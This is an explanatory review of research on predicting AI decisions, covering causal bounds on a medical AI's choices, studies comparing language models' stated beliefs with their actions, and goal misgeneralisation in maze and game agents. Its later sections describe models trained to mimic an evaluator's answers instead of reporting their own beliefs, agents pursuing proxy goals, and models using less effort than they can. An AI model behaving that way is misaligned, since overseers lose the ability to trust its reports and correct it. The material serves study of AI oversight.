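A made-up hospital, not one of the paper's examples, illustrates a successful prediction. Suppose that 90 per cent of its patients have high blood pressure. With treatment 1, 85 per cent of all patients have high blood pressure and recover. With treatment 0, 70 per cent have high blood pressure and fail to recover. The bound is 0.85 + 0.70 − 1 = +0.55. Even if the unseen tenth of patients respond as badly as possible to treatment 1 and as well as possible to treatment 0, treatment 1 cures 85 per cent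 of all patients and treatment 0 cures 30 per cent, so the AI will choose treatment 1.

Behaviour in rare situations is much harder to predict. Suppose the AI in this hospital also checks for a symptom, and only 5 per cent of patients have both the symptom and high blood pressure. Even if treatment 1 always worked for them and treatment 0 never did, the bound would be 0.05 ÷ 0.15 − 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or −0.33. It is this low because the second drug might cause the symptom in the tenth of patients who used to have low blood pressure, and nobody knows how they would respond. An observer who knew that the drug could not cause the symptom could give a better bound, but the theorem doesn't assume this knowledge.

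Grounding makes the real hospital one of the models that fit the records, so a treatment that the observer can rule out is actually worse for the new patients, not just worse in the AI's estimation. The AI can therefore be wrong about which treatment is better only where the records leave that question open, but unfortunately those are the situations in which a developer most wants a prediction.

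### Other hospitals and other changes

Records from additional environments can help. Theorem 2 covers an AI that is grounded in several environments, in some of which part of the new condition was already in place. Suppose the new patients will take two drugs, one fixing blood pressure and one fixing blood sugar. If only 30 per cent of patients in the first hospital have both at the new levels, the frequencies add up to 0.6 and nothing can follow. In a second hospital everyone already takes the blood-sugar drug, and 70 per cent have high blood pressure. The frequencies there add up to 1.4, so the observer may be able to rule out a treatment. (These figures are invented too.)

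The observer can also combine hospitals, using one to limit how badly treatment 1 could do and another to limit how well treatment 0 could do. An extra hospital never makes the bound worse, but it helps only if the AI is grounded there too, and only because it fixes something that the new environment will also fix. A hundred more hospitals like the first would add nothing, since the observer already has unlimited data from it.

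So far the observer and the AI have known exactly what would change. Theorem 3 deals with an AI that knows which variables will be affected but not how. For example, someone might tell it only that blood pressure works differently in the new population. The preference gap can then be anything from −1 to +1, whatever the records contain, and the observer can't rule out any decision. The AI might assume that every new patient will have exactly the blood pressure at which treatment 1 fails and treatment 0 works, or the reverse. A developer who can say only that "users will be different" is in this position.

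Usually a hospital knows something about its new patients. In another version of the example, the developers trained the AI mostly on young patients and want to use it for older ones, 90 per cent of whom have high blood pressure instead of 40 per cent. They don't know why the share is higher, but they give the AI the new figure. Theorem 4 then provides a bound for the patients with high blood pressure:

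gap for 1 over 0 ≥ 1 − (2 − 0.4 − 0.2) ÷ 0.9 = −0.56

The figures 0.4 and 0.2 are the same shares of the original patients as before. For treatment 0 over treatment 1 the bound is −1, which is no information at all. (The general formula in the paper's main text has a sign error, but the version in the appendix is correct.)

The observer can't predict how the AI will treat an older patient with high blood pressure, even though the AI has seen many patients with high blood pressure and treatment 1 cured all of them. Of every 90 older patients with high blood pressure, at least 50 would have had low blood pressure if blood pressure still worked as it did in the young, and these patients may respond quite differently to the treatment. Theorem 4 is also cautious, so the AI may be predictable even where the formula doesn't show it.

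### Relaxing the assumptions

A real AI will not know the exact effect of every treatment or always choose the best one, and it may have learned a slightly different goal. Bellot and colleagues therefore relax the corresponding assumptions one at a time. They also consider what the observer gains by knowing more about causes. The table applies the same formulas to their medical AI and to the made-up hospital above.

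| Assumption | Medical AI, worst gap for 1 over 0 | Medical AI, worst gap for 0 over 1 | Made-up hospital, worst gap for 1 over 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding | −0.40 | −0.80 | +0.55 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.90 | +0.35 |
| Proxy goal, agrees on 90% of successes | −0.64 | −0.82 | −0.24 |
| Proxy goal, agrees on 90% of successes and 90% of failures | −0.46 | −0.82 | +0.40 |
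| No hidden common cause | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.72 |

Under approximate grounding, the AI's beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to a chosen distance. The paper uses a total variation distance of 0.1, which lets the AI misplace up to a tenth of the probability for each treatment. It estimates the worst case by sampling random beliefs within that distance, and reports −0.55 and −0.88. The random samples missed the extremes, and the exact minima are −0.60 and −0.90. An observer who wants a guarantee needs the exact minimum, since sampling can make the worst case look safer than it is.

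A boundedly rational AI reliably rejects a worse decision only when the difference is large enough for it to notice. If the smallest noticeable difference is λ (lambda), the worst-case gap must exceed λ instead of zero. The paper gives no figures for this, but in the made-up hospital, an AI with λ = 0.4 would reliably choose treatment 1 if its beliefs were exact (a worst-case gap of 0.55), but not if they could be off by 0.1 (a gap of 0.35). An agent that follows the Boltzmann rule is even less predictable, because it occasionally takes a much worse action.

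The relaxation for a proxy goal is more troubling. Training can give an agent a goal other than the intended one, as it did with the maze agents discussed below. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' on at least 90 per cent of the patients who recover. The bound for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas of health relate, the bound is −1.

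This formula multiplies two numbers that are at most 1 and then subtracts 1, so its result is never positive. The observer therefore can't rule out any decision in any hospital under this assumption alone. The assumption limits how often the AI overlooks a recovery but not how often it counts a sick patient as healthy, so the AI might rate the results of treatment 0 highly. If the two ideas of health also agree on 90 per cent of the failures, the made-up hospital's bound rises to about +0.40. The paper doesn't include this two-way version, but it seems to be what a developer would need, because showing that a model values the outcomes we want is not enough without some evidence that it doesn't also value outcomes we don't want.

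Knowledge of causes, by contrast, tightens the bounds. The paper proves that the bounds improve if no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery once the observer accounts for some recorded variable, but it again gives no numbers. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, in which there is no such hidden factor at all. The observer can then use patients with high blood pressure to predict how anyone would respond if a drug raised theirs. All of these patients recover on treatment 1 and half recover on treatment 0, so the gap is exactly +0.5 and the AI will choose treatment 1.

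With this assumption, the observer can answer the question from the same records that were inconclusive before, because the assumption rules out both Model A and Model B. But it has to hold in the AI's world model as well as in the hospital. Bellot and colleagues suggest that one could tell the AI about the assumption, and the AI would then update its beliefs. The observer would still need some reason to think that it had.

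### Perceived fairness and perceived harm

Developers may also want to know whether an AI believes that its decisions are unfair or harmful. Both questions are about what would have happened to a person in the original patient population if their circumstances had been different.

The paper adapts a standard called counterfactual fairness. A decision is fair to a woman, for instance, if the AI expects the same result for her as if she had been a man. Suppose 60 per cent of the women given a treatment recover. The fairness gap is the share of the treated women who, in the AI's model, would have recovered as men, minus 0.6. Theorem 5 shows that the records allow any share from 0 to 1, so the gap can be anything from −0.6 to +0.4. Whatever the recovery rate, the range has a width of 1 and includes zero. An observer can therefore never establish from behaviour that the AI regards its decisions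 as unfair by this standard, or as even roughly fair.

On this account, a treatment harms a patient if the patient would have been better off with the alternative. Giving treatment 1 therefore harms those who would have recovered on treatment 0 but do not recover on treatment 1. Only 40 per cent of patients recover on treatment 0, so the AI must believe that giving treatment 1 harms between 0 and 40 per cent of patients. It must also believe that giving treatment 0 harms between 20 and 60 per cent. The lower limit is 20 per cent because the recovery rate is 20 percentage points higher on treatment 1, so at least that share of patients would recover on treatment 1 but not on treatment 0.

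The formula printed in the paper's Theorem 6 is slightly different and gives the share of patients who would recover on both treatments. It happens to produce the same range for the harm done by treatment 1, but it gives the wrong range for treatment 0, 0 to 0.4. The main conclusion, that behaviour limits what the AI can believe about harm, still holds after the correction.

The contrast arises because the AI has given both treatments and is grounded in the results of each, whereas nobody has observed what would have happened to a woman if she had been a man. It also depends on the definition of fairness. An appendix considers direct discrimination, defined by how results would differ if a person's sex changed and everything else the AI observes stayed the same. Behaviour does constrain what the AI can believe about that difference.

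### Does the agent have a world model?

These results all assume that a causal model guides the AI's choices. Bellot and colleagues support this assumption with theorems showing that sufficiently capable agents must have learned such a model.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that chooses well after a large range of changes to its environment. By changing the environment gradually and noting where the agent's best decision switches, an observer can work out which variables cause which, and how strongly. The recovered causal model is exact if the agent always chooses perfectly, and if its choices fall slightly short of the best, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The proof assumes that the agent's utility is known and that its decision doesn't alter anything else in the environment that affects the result, so it wouldn't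 cover a treatment that itself changed a relevant variable such as blood pressure.

This theorem is hard to use for predicting what the medical AI will do. To apply it, we would already have to know that the AI chooses well after many changes, presumably including the second drug, which is what the observer was trying to find out. And if the AI were that robust, its world model would be close to the truth, so the hospital could predict its choice by running a trial of the two treatments in patients who take the second drug.

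Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, rely on competence at long tasks in a single environment. Their agent receives goals made up of several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. It achieves each goal with at least 1 − δ (delta) times the probability that the best possible agent would. By asking it to choose between pairs of incompatible goals, one can estimate the probability P that an action leads to a given result. For goals of up to n steps, the error is at most

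√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent falls short by at most 10 per cent, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of ten steps and 0.07 for goals of a hundred. The relative error can still be large for rare events. An agent can therefore be very competent without having learned the improbable consequences of its actions, some of which may be important for safety.

The medical AI makes one decision per patient and sees the result. A second theorem in the same paper shows that an agent that aims only at the immediate result of an action need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if it is perfect. To choose the better treatment, it only has to know which one is better. So the argument for world models is much stronger for agents that carry out long tasks than for the example that Bellot and colleagues use.

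Richens and colleagues also assumed that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes both assumptions, which makes the result more relevant to language models, since they usually choose their words partly at random. These theorems show that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct how its environment responds to its actions. But they don't show that the agent uses this information when it meets something new, and they don't provide a model of hidden causes like the ones that separated Model A from Model B.

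Bellot and colleagues cite a third argument, by Halpern and Piermont, that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it had a causal model. But Richens and colleagues note that current agents don't satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice.

### Worst cases and release

The theorems also assume that the observer's records include the agent's utility as a number. For a medical AI, recovery may be a reasonable stand-in for utility, but a general assistant produces no such number. An observer who must also infer the goal will have wider bounds than the ones above, because that inference is ambiguous.

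It is less clear that a release decision should depend on the worst case. Bellot and colleagues list relying on it as a possible limitation, because their bounds include every behaviour that fits the records, however far-fetched the beliefs behind it. They contrast this with an approach by Bengio and colleagues, which uses the data to give each theory of the world a probability and then calculates a probability of harm.

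A simple count, which is not in the paper, shows how much the choice can matter. If we keep the five types of patient, the records don't settle whether types 2, 3 and 5 would recover on each treatment with high blood pressure. That leaves six yes-or-no questions, with 64 possible combinations of answers. The AI would prefer treatment 1 in 42 of these, be indifferent in 15, and prefer treatment 0 in only 7. So the AI could be more likely to choose treatment 1 even with a bound of −0.4. But the records give no reason to treat the 64 combinations as equally probable, and the 7 include Model B, which leads to disaster.

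The worst-case standard seems right when a wrong choice would be catastrophic and the developer has no good reason to consider any of the possibilities improbable. If the developer also applied it to mistakes that doctors would notice and correct within a day, almost nothing could be released. Even a positive bound is useful only if it rules out the decision the developer is worried about. The observer can rule out decisions that are bad by the AI's own goal, but a dangerous decision can serve that goal very well.

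Several of the paper's other limitations matter more for AI agents than for a single choice of treatment. Its causal models exclude feedback loops, in which an action changes the conditions for later actions, and those actions then affect the original variables. It assumes unlimited data, so with a few hundred records the true bounds would be less certain than the calculated ones. It also assumes that the AI maximises expected utility, whereas a developer might train a model never to take certain harmful actions, whatever the benefit. Such a rule could make the model more predictable than the theorems suggest, if it held in the new environment.

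The theorems also make no use of language. One could ask a language model which treatment it would choose for patients who take the second drug. Bellot and colleagues mention this possibility but caution that the model's answer may not match its behaviour.

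## Language models making decisions

Unlike the medical AI in the theorems, a language model can answer questions about what it expects. An observer can ask it how likely a patient is to have a disease, then check whether its decisions about that patient fit the answer. Two studies from September and October 2026 compare models' beliefs with their decisions. Inferred beliefs predicted one-off judgements well, at least in strong models, but predicted the moves of an agent in a grid much less well.

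### Sixteen answers about one patient

Smolin and Wilder ran their belief check on nine language models, with 500 cases in each of three fields. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. One patient was a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure. The second set of cases came from Werewolf, a game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to vote them out. The model read a game's transcript and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. The remaining cases described social-science experiments, and the model predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result.

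The researchers collected 16 answers for each case. In three prompts they asked for a probability, as a number, as a range or in words such as "somewhat likely". In another they asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 prompts included a decision rule, framed in one of three ways. For instance, a rule to screen anyone whose probability of disease is at least 20 per cent is equivalent to a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise. It is also equivalent to an instruction to treat missing an ill patient as four times as bad as screening a healthy one. A model that maximises its expected score would make the same decision under all three framings.

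Smolin and Wilder represented the model's degree of belief by a single hidden number between 0 and 1. They treated the 16 answers as independent once this number is fixed, so it has to account for everything the answers have in common. For the yes-or-no decisions, their formula amounts to

log-odds of yes = steepness × (log-odds of the belief − log-odds of the threshold)

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The threshold is the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes and no, and the steepness measures how sharply its answers change around that point. With a threshold of 0.2 and a steepness of 2, a model screens a patient with probability 0.16 if its belief is 0.1, and with probability 0.88 if its belief is 0.4. With a steepness of 0.5, these probabilities are 0.40 and 0.62, so the belief says much less about the decision.

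The steepness must be positive, so a higher belief always makes a yes more likely. Without this requirement, the hidden number could simply be a code for the model's answers. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions allow 8,192 sets of answers, and a number with four decimal places has enough values to label them all. If the thresholds are perfectly sharp, the requirement leaves at most 14 sets, because each decision can switch only once, from no to yes, as the belief rises from 0 to 1. Real answers are noisier, but a model would still fit badly if it screened one patient under the 33 per cent rule and not the 5 per cent rule, and did the opposite for another patient.

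Smolin and Wilder estimated the thresholds and steepnesses from some cases and made predictions for others. For each new case, they inferred the belief from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They measured success partly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. The strongest models came close to switching decisions at a fixed threshold of belief. The weaker models' decisions also shifted in the right direction as the belief rose, but followed it only loosely. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves made no detectable difference.

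The researchers also tested the formula on kinds of question they had not used to fit it. They fitted it to two framings and predicted answers under the third, using the threshold stated in the instruction. They did the same across fields, for example predicting Werewolf votes from the medical cases and the social-science forecasts. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the framing and the field were new, accounting for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. For the weaker models, the predictions became considerably worse.

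This is the most encouraging evidence so far that a belief inferred in one setting can predict decisions in another. But the settings were closely related, because every decision depended on the same yes-or-no question for which the model gave a probability, and most of the prompts also specified the model's goal. An observer of a deployed agent may have to infer both the relevant question and the goal.

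### How good is a stated probability?

Collecting 16 answers about every case would be impractical for most purposes, so Smolin and Wilder checked how much an observer loses by asking only for a single numerical probability. For the best models, that answer had over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other answers, but it was a considerably worse summary for weak models.

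A stated probability can be informative even if the model doesn't apply it literally. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act when given an equivalent probability threshold. An observer who relied on the stated odds would therefore predict too many acceptances, but one who had seen the models bet before could correct for this. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

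The belief also depends on the reasoning that precedes it. In a further experiment with two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the researchers had each model reason about the same case five times without stating a probability. They then had the model continue each piece of reasoning five times and give a probability. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers about a given case.

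An observer can therefore predict a model's decision better from a probability the model states after the same reasoning than from one it states in a separate conversation. The separate conversation usually still helps, since both start from the same trained model. But a belief that a developer measures before release describes a range of possible runs, and in a particular run the model may reason its way to a different belief.

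### The belief-action gap

An agent has to act on its beliefs repeatedly. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, in a nine-by-nine grid. To reach the goal, the model had to fetch a key and go through a locked door. At every step it received the whole map as text, but no record of its earlier moves. It then reasoned about the map and moved up, down, left or right. The researchers analysed 200 runs, with a total of 3,194 moves.

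They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs from its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a particular fact from the activations, such as the agent's position or whether it has the key. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, with the Boltzmann rule, to estimate how much the model valued each state.

The belief-action gap is the expected value that an agent loses by making its actual move instead of the best move given its beliefs. For example, the agent might be 70 per cent sure that it is on square X and 30 per cent sure that it is on square Y (these figures are invented).

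| Move | Value if on X | Value if on Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 1 | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 |
| Right | 1 | 5 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 |

If the agent moves right, the gap is 3.1 − 2.2 = 0.9. If it moves up, the gap is zero even if it is on Y, because up was the better move given its beliefs. An agent that knew its square would move up on X and right on Y, and could expect 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3. Knowing the square therefore raises the expected value by 4.3 − 3.1 = 1.2. Better information could recover this 1.2 but would not correct an agent that ignores its own beliefs.

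Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with the moves it made when they forced it to answer at once.

| Average over 3,194 moves | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning brought the moves closer to the estimated beliefs, although those beliefs became less precise. For states outside their training data, the probes located the agent's exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from more precise beliefs about the grid.

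The size of the gap is hard to interpret because it depends on how accurately the researchers inferred the model's values. In unseen states, the inferred values predicted only 45.2 per cent of moves made after reasoning and 29.2 per cent of moves made without it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in the inferred values. The researchers also fitted the values separately for each condition, so the gap may have been smaller after reasoning partly because the values fitted those moves better.

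Missing information in the activations doesn't fully explain the weak predictions. In a separate experiment in a grid with four rooms, the same method predicted 45.4 per cent of the model's own moves from its activations, but 96.0 per cent of the optimal moves when the researchers trained it on those instead.

Three moves illustrate the problem without relying on inferred values. In each, the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, yet correctly reported the wall when the researchers asked separately about the same position. The researchers picked these three cases because the model had failed, so they don't show how often this happens. The separate question may also have prompted the model to work out something it had not used when it moved.

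### Changing moves without changing beliefs

Okcu and colleagues also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned, by interrupting it at many points in 1,276 decisions and forcing it to choose. On average, the model changed its preferred move six times before settling, which it typically did about halfway through its reasoning.

For a smaller set of decisions, the model also answered six questions about the current position at each point, such as whether there was a wall on the left. Only 14 of the 682 changes in its preferred move coincided with at least one answer becoming correct or incorrect. The model switched from an optimal move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers were correct throughout. An observer who monitored only these reported beliefs would have seen no error in those cases.

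Adding the reports to information about the model's current preferences and progress improved predictions of whether the model would abandon an optimal move within the next three sentences. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.334, compared with 0.066 for random guessing.

The reasoning text had a much stronger influence on the move. The researchers inserted a sentence saying that the model had looked at the grid again and that its second-choice move was correct. When the model had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, it switched its preference to the second choice every time. Even when that probability had been 0.95 or more, it switched in 62.5 per cent of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6 per cent of cases. Someone who knows the model's goal and its beliefs about the grid may therefore still mispredict its move if a misleading sentence appears in its reasoning.

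### Wrong maps and useless keys

A bad move can also be a sensible response to a mistaken belief. Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for such cases in February 2026, using the same model in grids that varied in size and number of walls (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*). They decoded a complete map of the grid from the model's activations before it reasoned, then calculated the best moves on that map.

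On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map. The paper attributes a substantial share of the failures to inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of interest in the goal.

This explanation is plausible, but the decoded maps didn't improve prediction overall. About 87 per cent of the moves were optimal in the real grid, so an observer who ignored the activations and assumed that the model had an accurate map would have predicted the moves slightly better. Some of the matches with the decoded map must also be due to chance, because open grids often have two equally good moves. In grids with the most walls, only 37.4 per cent of the mistaken moves were optimal on the decoded map.

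The same study found a mistake about the goal that no map would reveal. In a grid with a key and a locked door, the model reached the goal every time, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. When the door was removed, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time.

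Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Whatever the cause, the assumption that the model wanted to reach the goal predicted almost every move while the key was useful, but that success did not reveal that a useless key would distract the model.

### Ability that a model leaves unused

A model may also have a suitable goal and accurate beliefs but make too little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities to achieve a given goal:

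goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

One of the tasks was to build the tallest tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. Suppose that random choices give an average height of 14 centimetres, the model should reach 18 given its measuring skill, and it achieves 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 14) ÷ (18 − 14), or 0.5. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the skill it has.

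The researchers estimated each ability by testing it separately. Every model they tested took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat but did not eliminate the difference.

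The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting finding is that the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. If that holds more widely, a developer could measure how fully a model uses its abilities on a few tasks and apply the result to others. Everitt and colleagues suggest using hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields to establish this. Their own tasks all involved blocks.

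The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, which limits its use in release decisions. A model that stops taking measurements early may be careless, or it may prefer short answers because of its training. Both would lower the score, but they lead to different predictions for a task in which a short answer is also the best one.

### Why the two tests disagree

The scores in the two 2026 tests are not directly comparable. Smolin and Wilder's concordance measures how often predictions put pairs of cases in the right order, while the grid's 45.2 per cent is the share of moves that the inferred values predicted exactly. Still, the strong models' decisions were clearly predictable from their beliefs, while gpt-oss-20b sometimes made decisions that did not reflect information it could report correctly.

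Model strength is the best-supported explanation. Smolin and Wilder compared nine models on the same cases, and the more capable ones were generally more predictable. But they did not include gpt-oss-20b, the only model in the grid study, so it is unclear how much the gap would shrink for a stronger model.

The difference may also lie in the task. A screening decision ends with the model's answer, while the value of a move in the grid depends on later moves. The model received the complete map at every step, so forgetting cannot explain its failures in the grid. Poor planning could, but neither study gave the same model both kinds of task. Smolin and Wilder say that predictions from beliefs still need testing beyond one-off decisions.

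The two studies also measured beliefs differently. Smolin and Wilder inferred them from answers, while Okcu and colleagues used probes to read them from activations. In 15 positions, Okcu and colleagues also asked the model whether a wall blocked each direction. The model's answers were always right, while the probes were right between 73 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction and on whether the model had already reasoned. The probes may therefore have missed things that the model could report. But the researchers did not recalculate the belief-action gap from the model's answers, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

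Smolin and Wilder could also infer goals more easily, because they usually stated the decision rule in the prompt and, in their main test, fitted a separate threshold to each kind of decision. Okcu and colleagues had to infer the value of every state from the model's moves. A developer who wants to predict a long-running agent faces a problem closer to that of Okcu and colleagues, so good predictions of a strong model's one-off judgements would not be enough to support releasing it as an agent.

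### Can a model's answers be trusted?

A model might state probabilities that fit its decisions and still not report what it knows. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) ask whether developers can train a model to report its beliefs honestly, even about things they can't check.

In the paper, an answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is what the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report gives an honest decision that is not truthful. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, truthful and honest answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Rewarding true answers then also rewards honest ones, which looks like a way to train honesty.

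The difficulty is knowing what the agent will do outside training. Suppose a developer trains a model to say whether code is correct, and an engineer checks its answers. The engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, so a model earns full reward whether it reports its own belief or predicts what the engineer will say. The two approaches give different answers only when the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper calls a model that gives the evaluator's answer an evaluation simulator.

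The main theorem says that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent if three conditions hold:

- The evaluator is always right during training.
- The evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training.

The result is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. If the engineer always approves code with a particular fault, the model earns the most reward by approving it too. Under further technical assumptions, every agent that is fully capable by the training objective is then an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes by the engineer need not have this effect, because the model cannot learn to predict them.

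The main theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that this kind of training can't guarantee honesty, but not how likely a model is to be dishonest. It also assumes that training is indifferent between solutions that earn the same reward, which is a strong condition. A real training method may favour some of these solutions over others. If it favoured honest agents, the theorem would not apply, but a developer would need evidence of that preference.

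Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. These assumptions make the problem easier. If a model were asked whether some code was "safe" but had no corresponding concept, it would be unclear what an honest answer would be.

Developers could still try to make honesty more likely by using feedback that depends on more than the model's behaviour. The paper suggests interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. These methods will not be simple to use. In the grid studies, probes recovered only an approximate position from the activations, and when Okcu and colleagues pushed the activations towards a chosen move, the model made that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than after a random push of the same size.

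The theorem also allows a model to be tested after training, although consistency alone is not a sufficient test. An evaluation simulator could do well on Smolin and Wilder's 16 questions if its probabilities and decisions both followed what a human expert would conclude. Smolin and Wilder ran one check that could expose some hidden knowledge. If a model's decision used information that was missing from its inferred belief, the decision should help predict who was really ill, beyond what the belief alone predicts. For the most capable models, this extra information was small on average, below 5 per cent on the scale they used. But they could run this check only because they knew which patients had kidney disease, and a developer has no such record for the questions the theorem is about.

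## Maze agents trained on successive goals

The evaluation simulator that Friedl and colleagues describe is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Games and small mazes are convenient for studying this failure because researchers know exactly what they rewarded and can see where the agent goes.

### Competence with the wrong goal

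In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, often passing the coin on the way. They had correctly rewarded it for reaching the coin, but running to the right earned the same reward in every training level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of those levels greatly reduced the problem.

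An agent can also fail in a new setting because it stops being competent. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show both this failure and competent pursuit of the wrong goal in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept collecting penalties, although it could see them. Following the anti-expert led to a much lower score than getting stuck, which scores around zero.

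Shah and colleagues borrow from the intentional stance and count any task that the agent's behaviour solves well as a goal. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the agent could also have achieved the intended goal in the new setting. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal is easier to predict than a broken one, because an observer who knows that goal can predict what the agent will do.

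It is hard to know in advance which wrong goal an agent will pursue. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward in training had not distinguished between pursuing the colour and pursuing the shape.

### One score per object

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict such choices from an agent's training. Their agents see an eight-by-eight maze as an image and get a reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each. The researchers then gave copies of these agents a second round of training on another object, which produced 96 more. They also trained agents in mazes with a distractor, a second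 object that had no effect on reward, for a total of 298 agents. (The paper's figure of 190 training pipelines, or sequences of stages, seems to count only the agents added at this last step, since 108 + 190 = 298.)

The researchers then tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every possible pair from a set of 24 objects. Some objects had a colour or shape the agent had never seen as a goal. The agent made 100 attempts in each environment, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

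To summarise an agent's choices, they gave each object a score using the Elo system, which rates chess players from their results. The probability of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores, which strongly restricts the preferences the scores can represent. If an agent chooses A over B four times out of five, and B over C four times out of five, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, so it must choose A over C about 94 per cent of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

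Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. A single ranking described most of each agent's behaviour, even though the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects and could easily have behaved erratically.

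This is a test of consistency and does not yet provide evidence about training. The scores came from watching the same agent in the same kind of maze, and each object in a held-out pair had also appeared in about 17 of the pairs used for fitting.

### Early goals that persist

The scores also show which features of the training object an agent valued. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and cared only a little about diamonds.

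Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds, even though the second stage never rewarded either. An observer who assumed that an agent pursues only the last goal it was trained on would not have predicted this.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited how much it came to value the new one. Training on a red cross after a red diamond made the agent value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The order of the stages therefore mattered when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

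### Replaying the training in miniature

Latent policy gradients, the method Brown and Young propose, simulates an agent's training on a very small model of the agent. The real network has 4.8 million parameters. The model has ten hidden, or latent, numbers, which determine how much the agent values each of four colours and six shapes. It makes a prediction as follows:

1. Add the value of an object's colour to the value of its shape.
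2. Convert the totals into probabilities of choosing each object with the Boltzmann rule, counting "reaches neither" as an option worth zero.
3. For the first training stage, adjust the values in the direction that makes reaching the goal more likely. Some features change faster than others.
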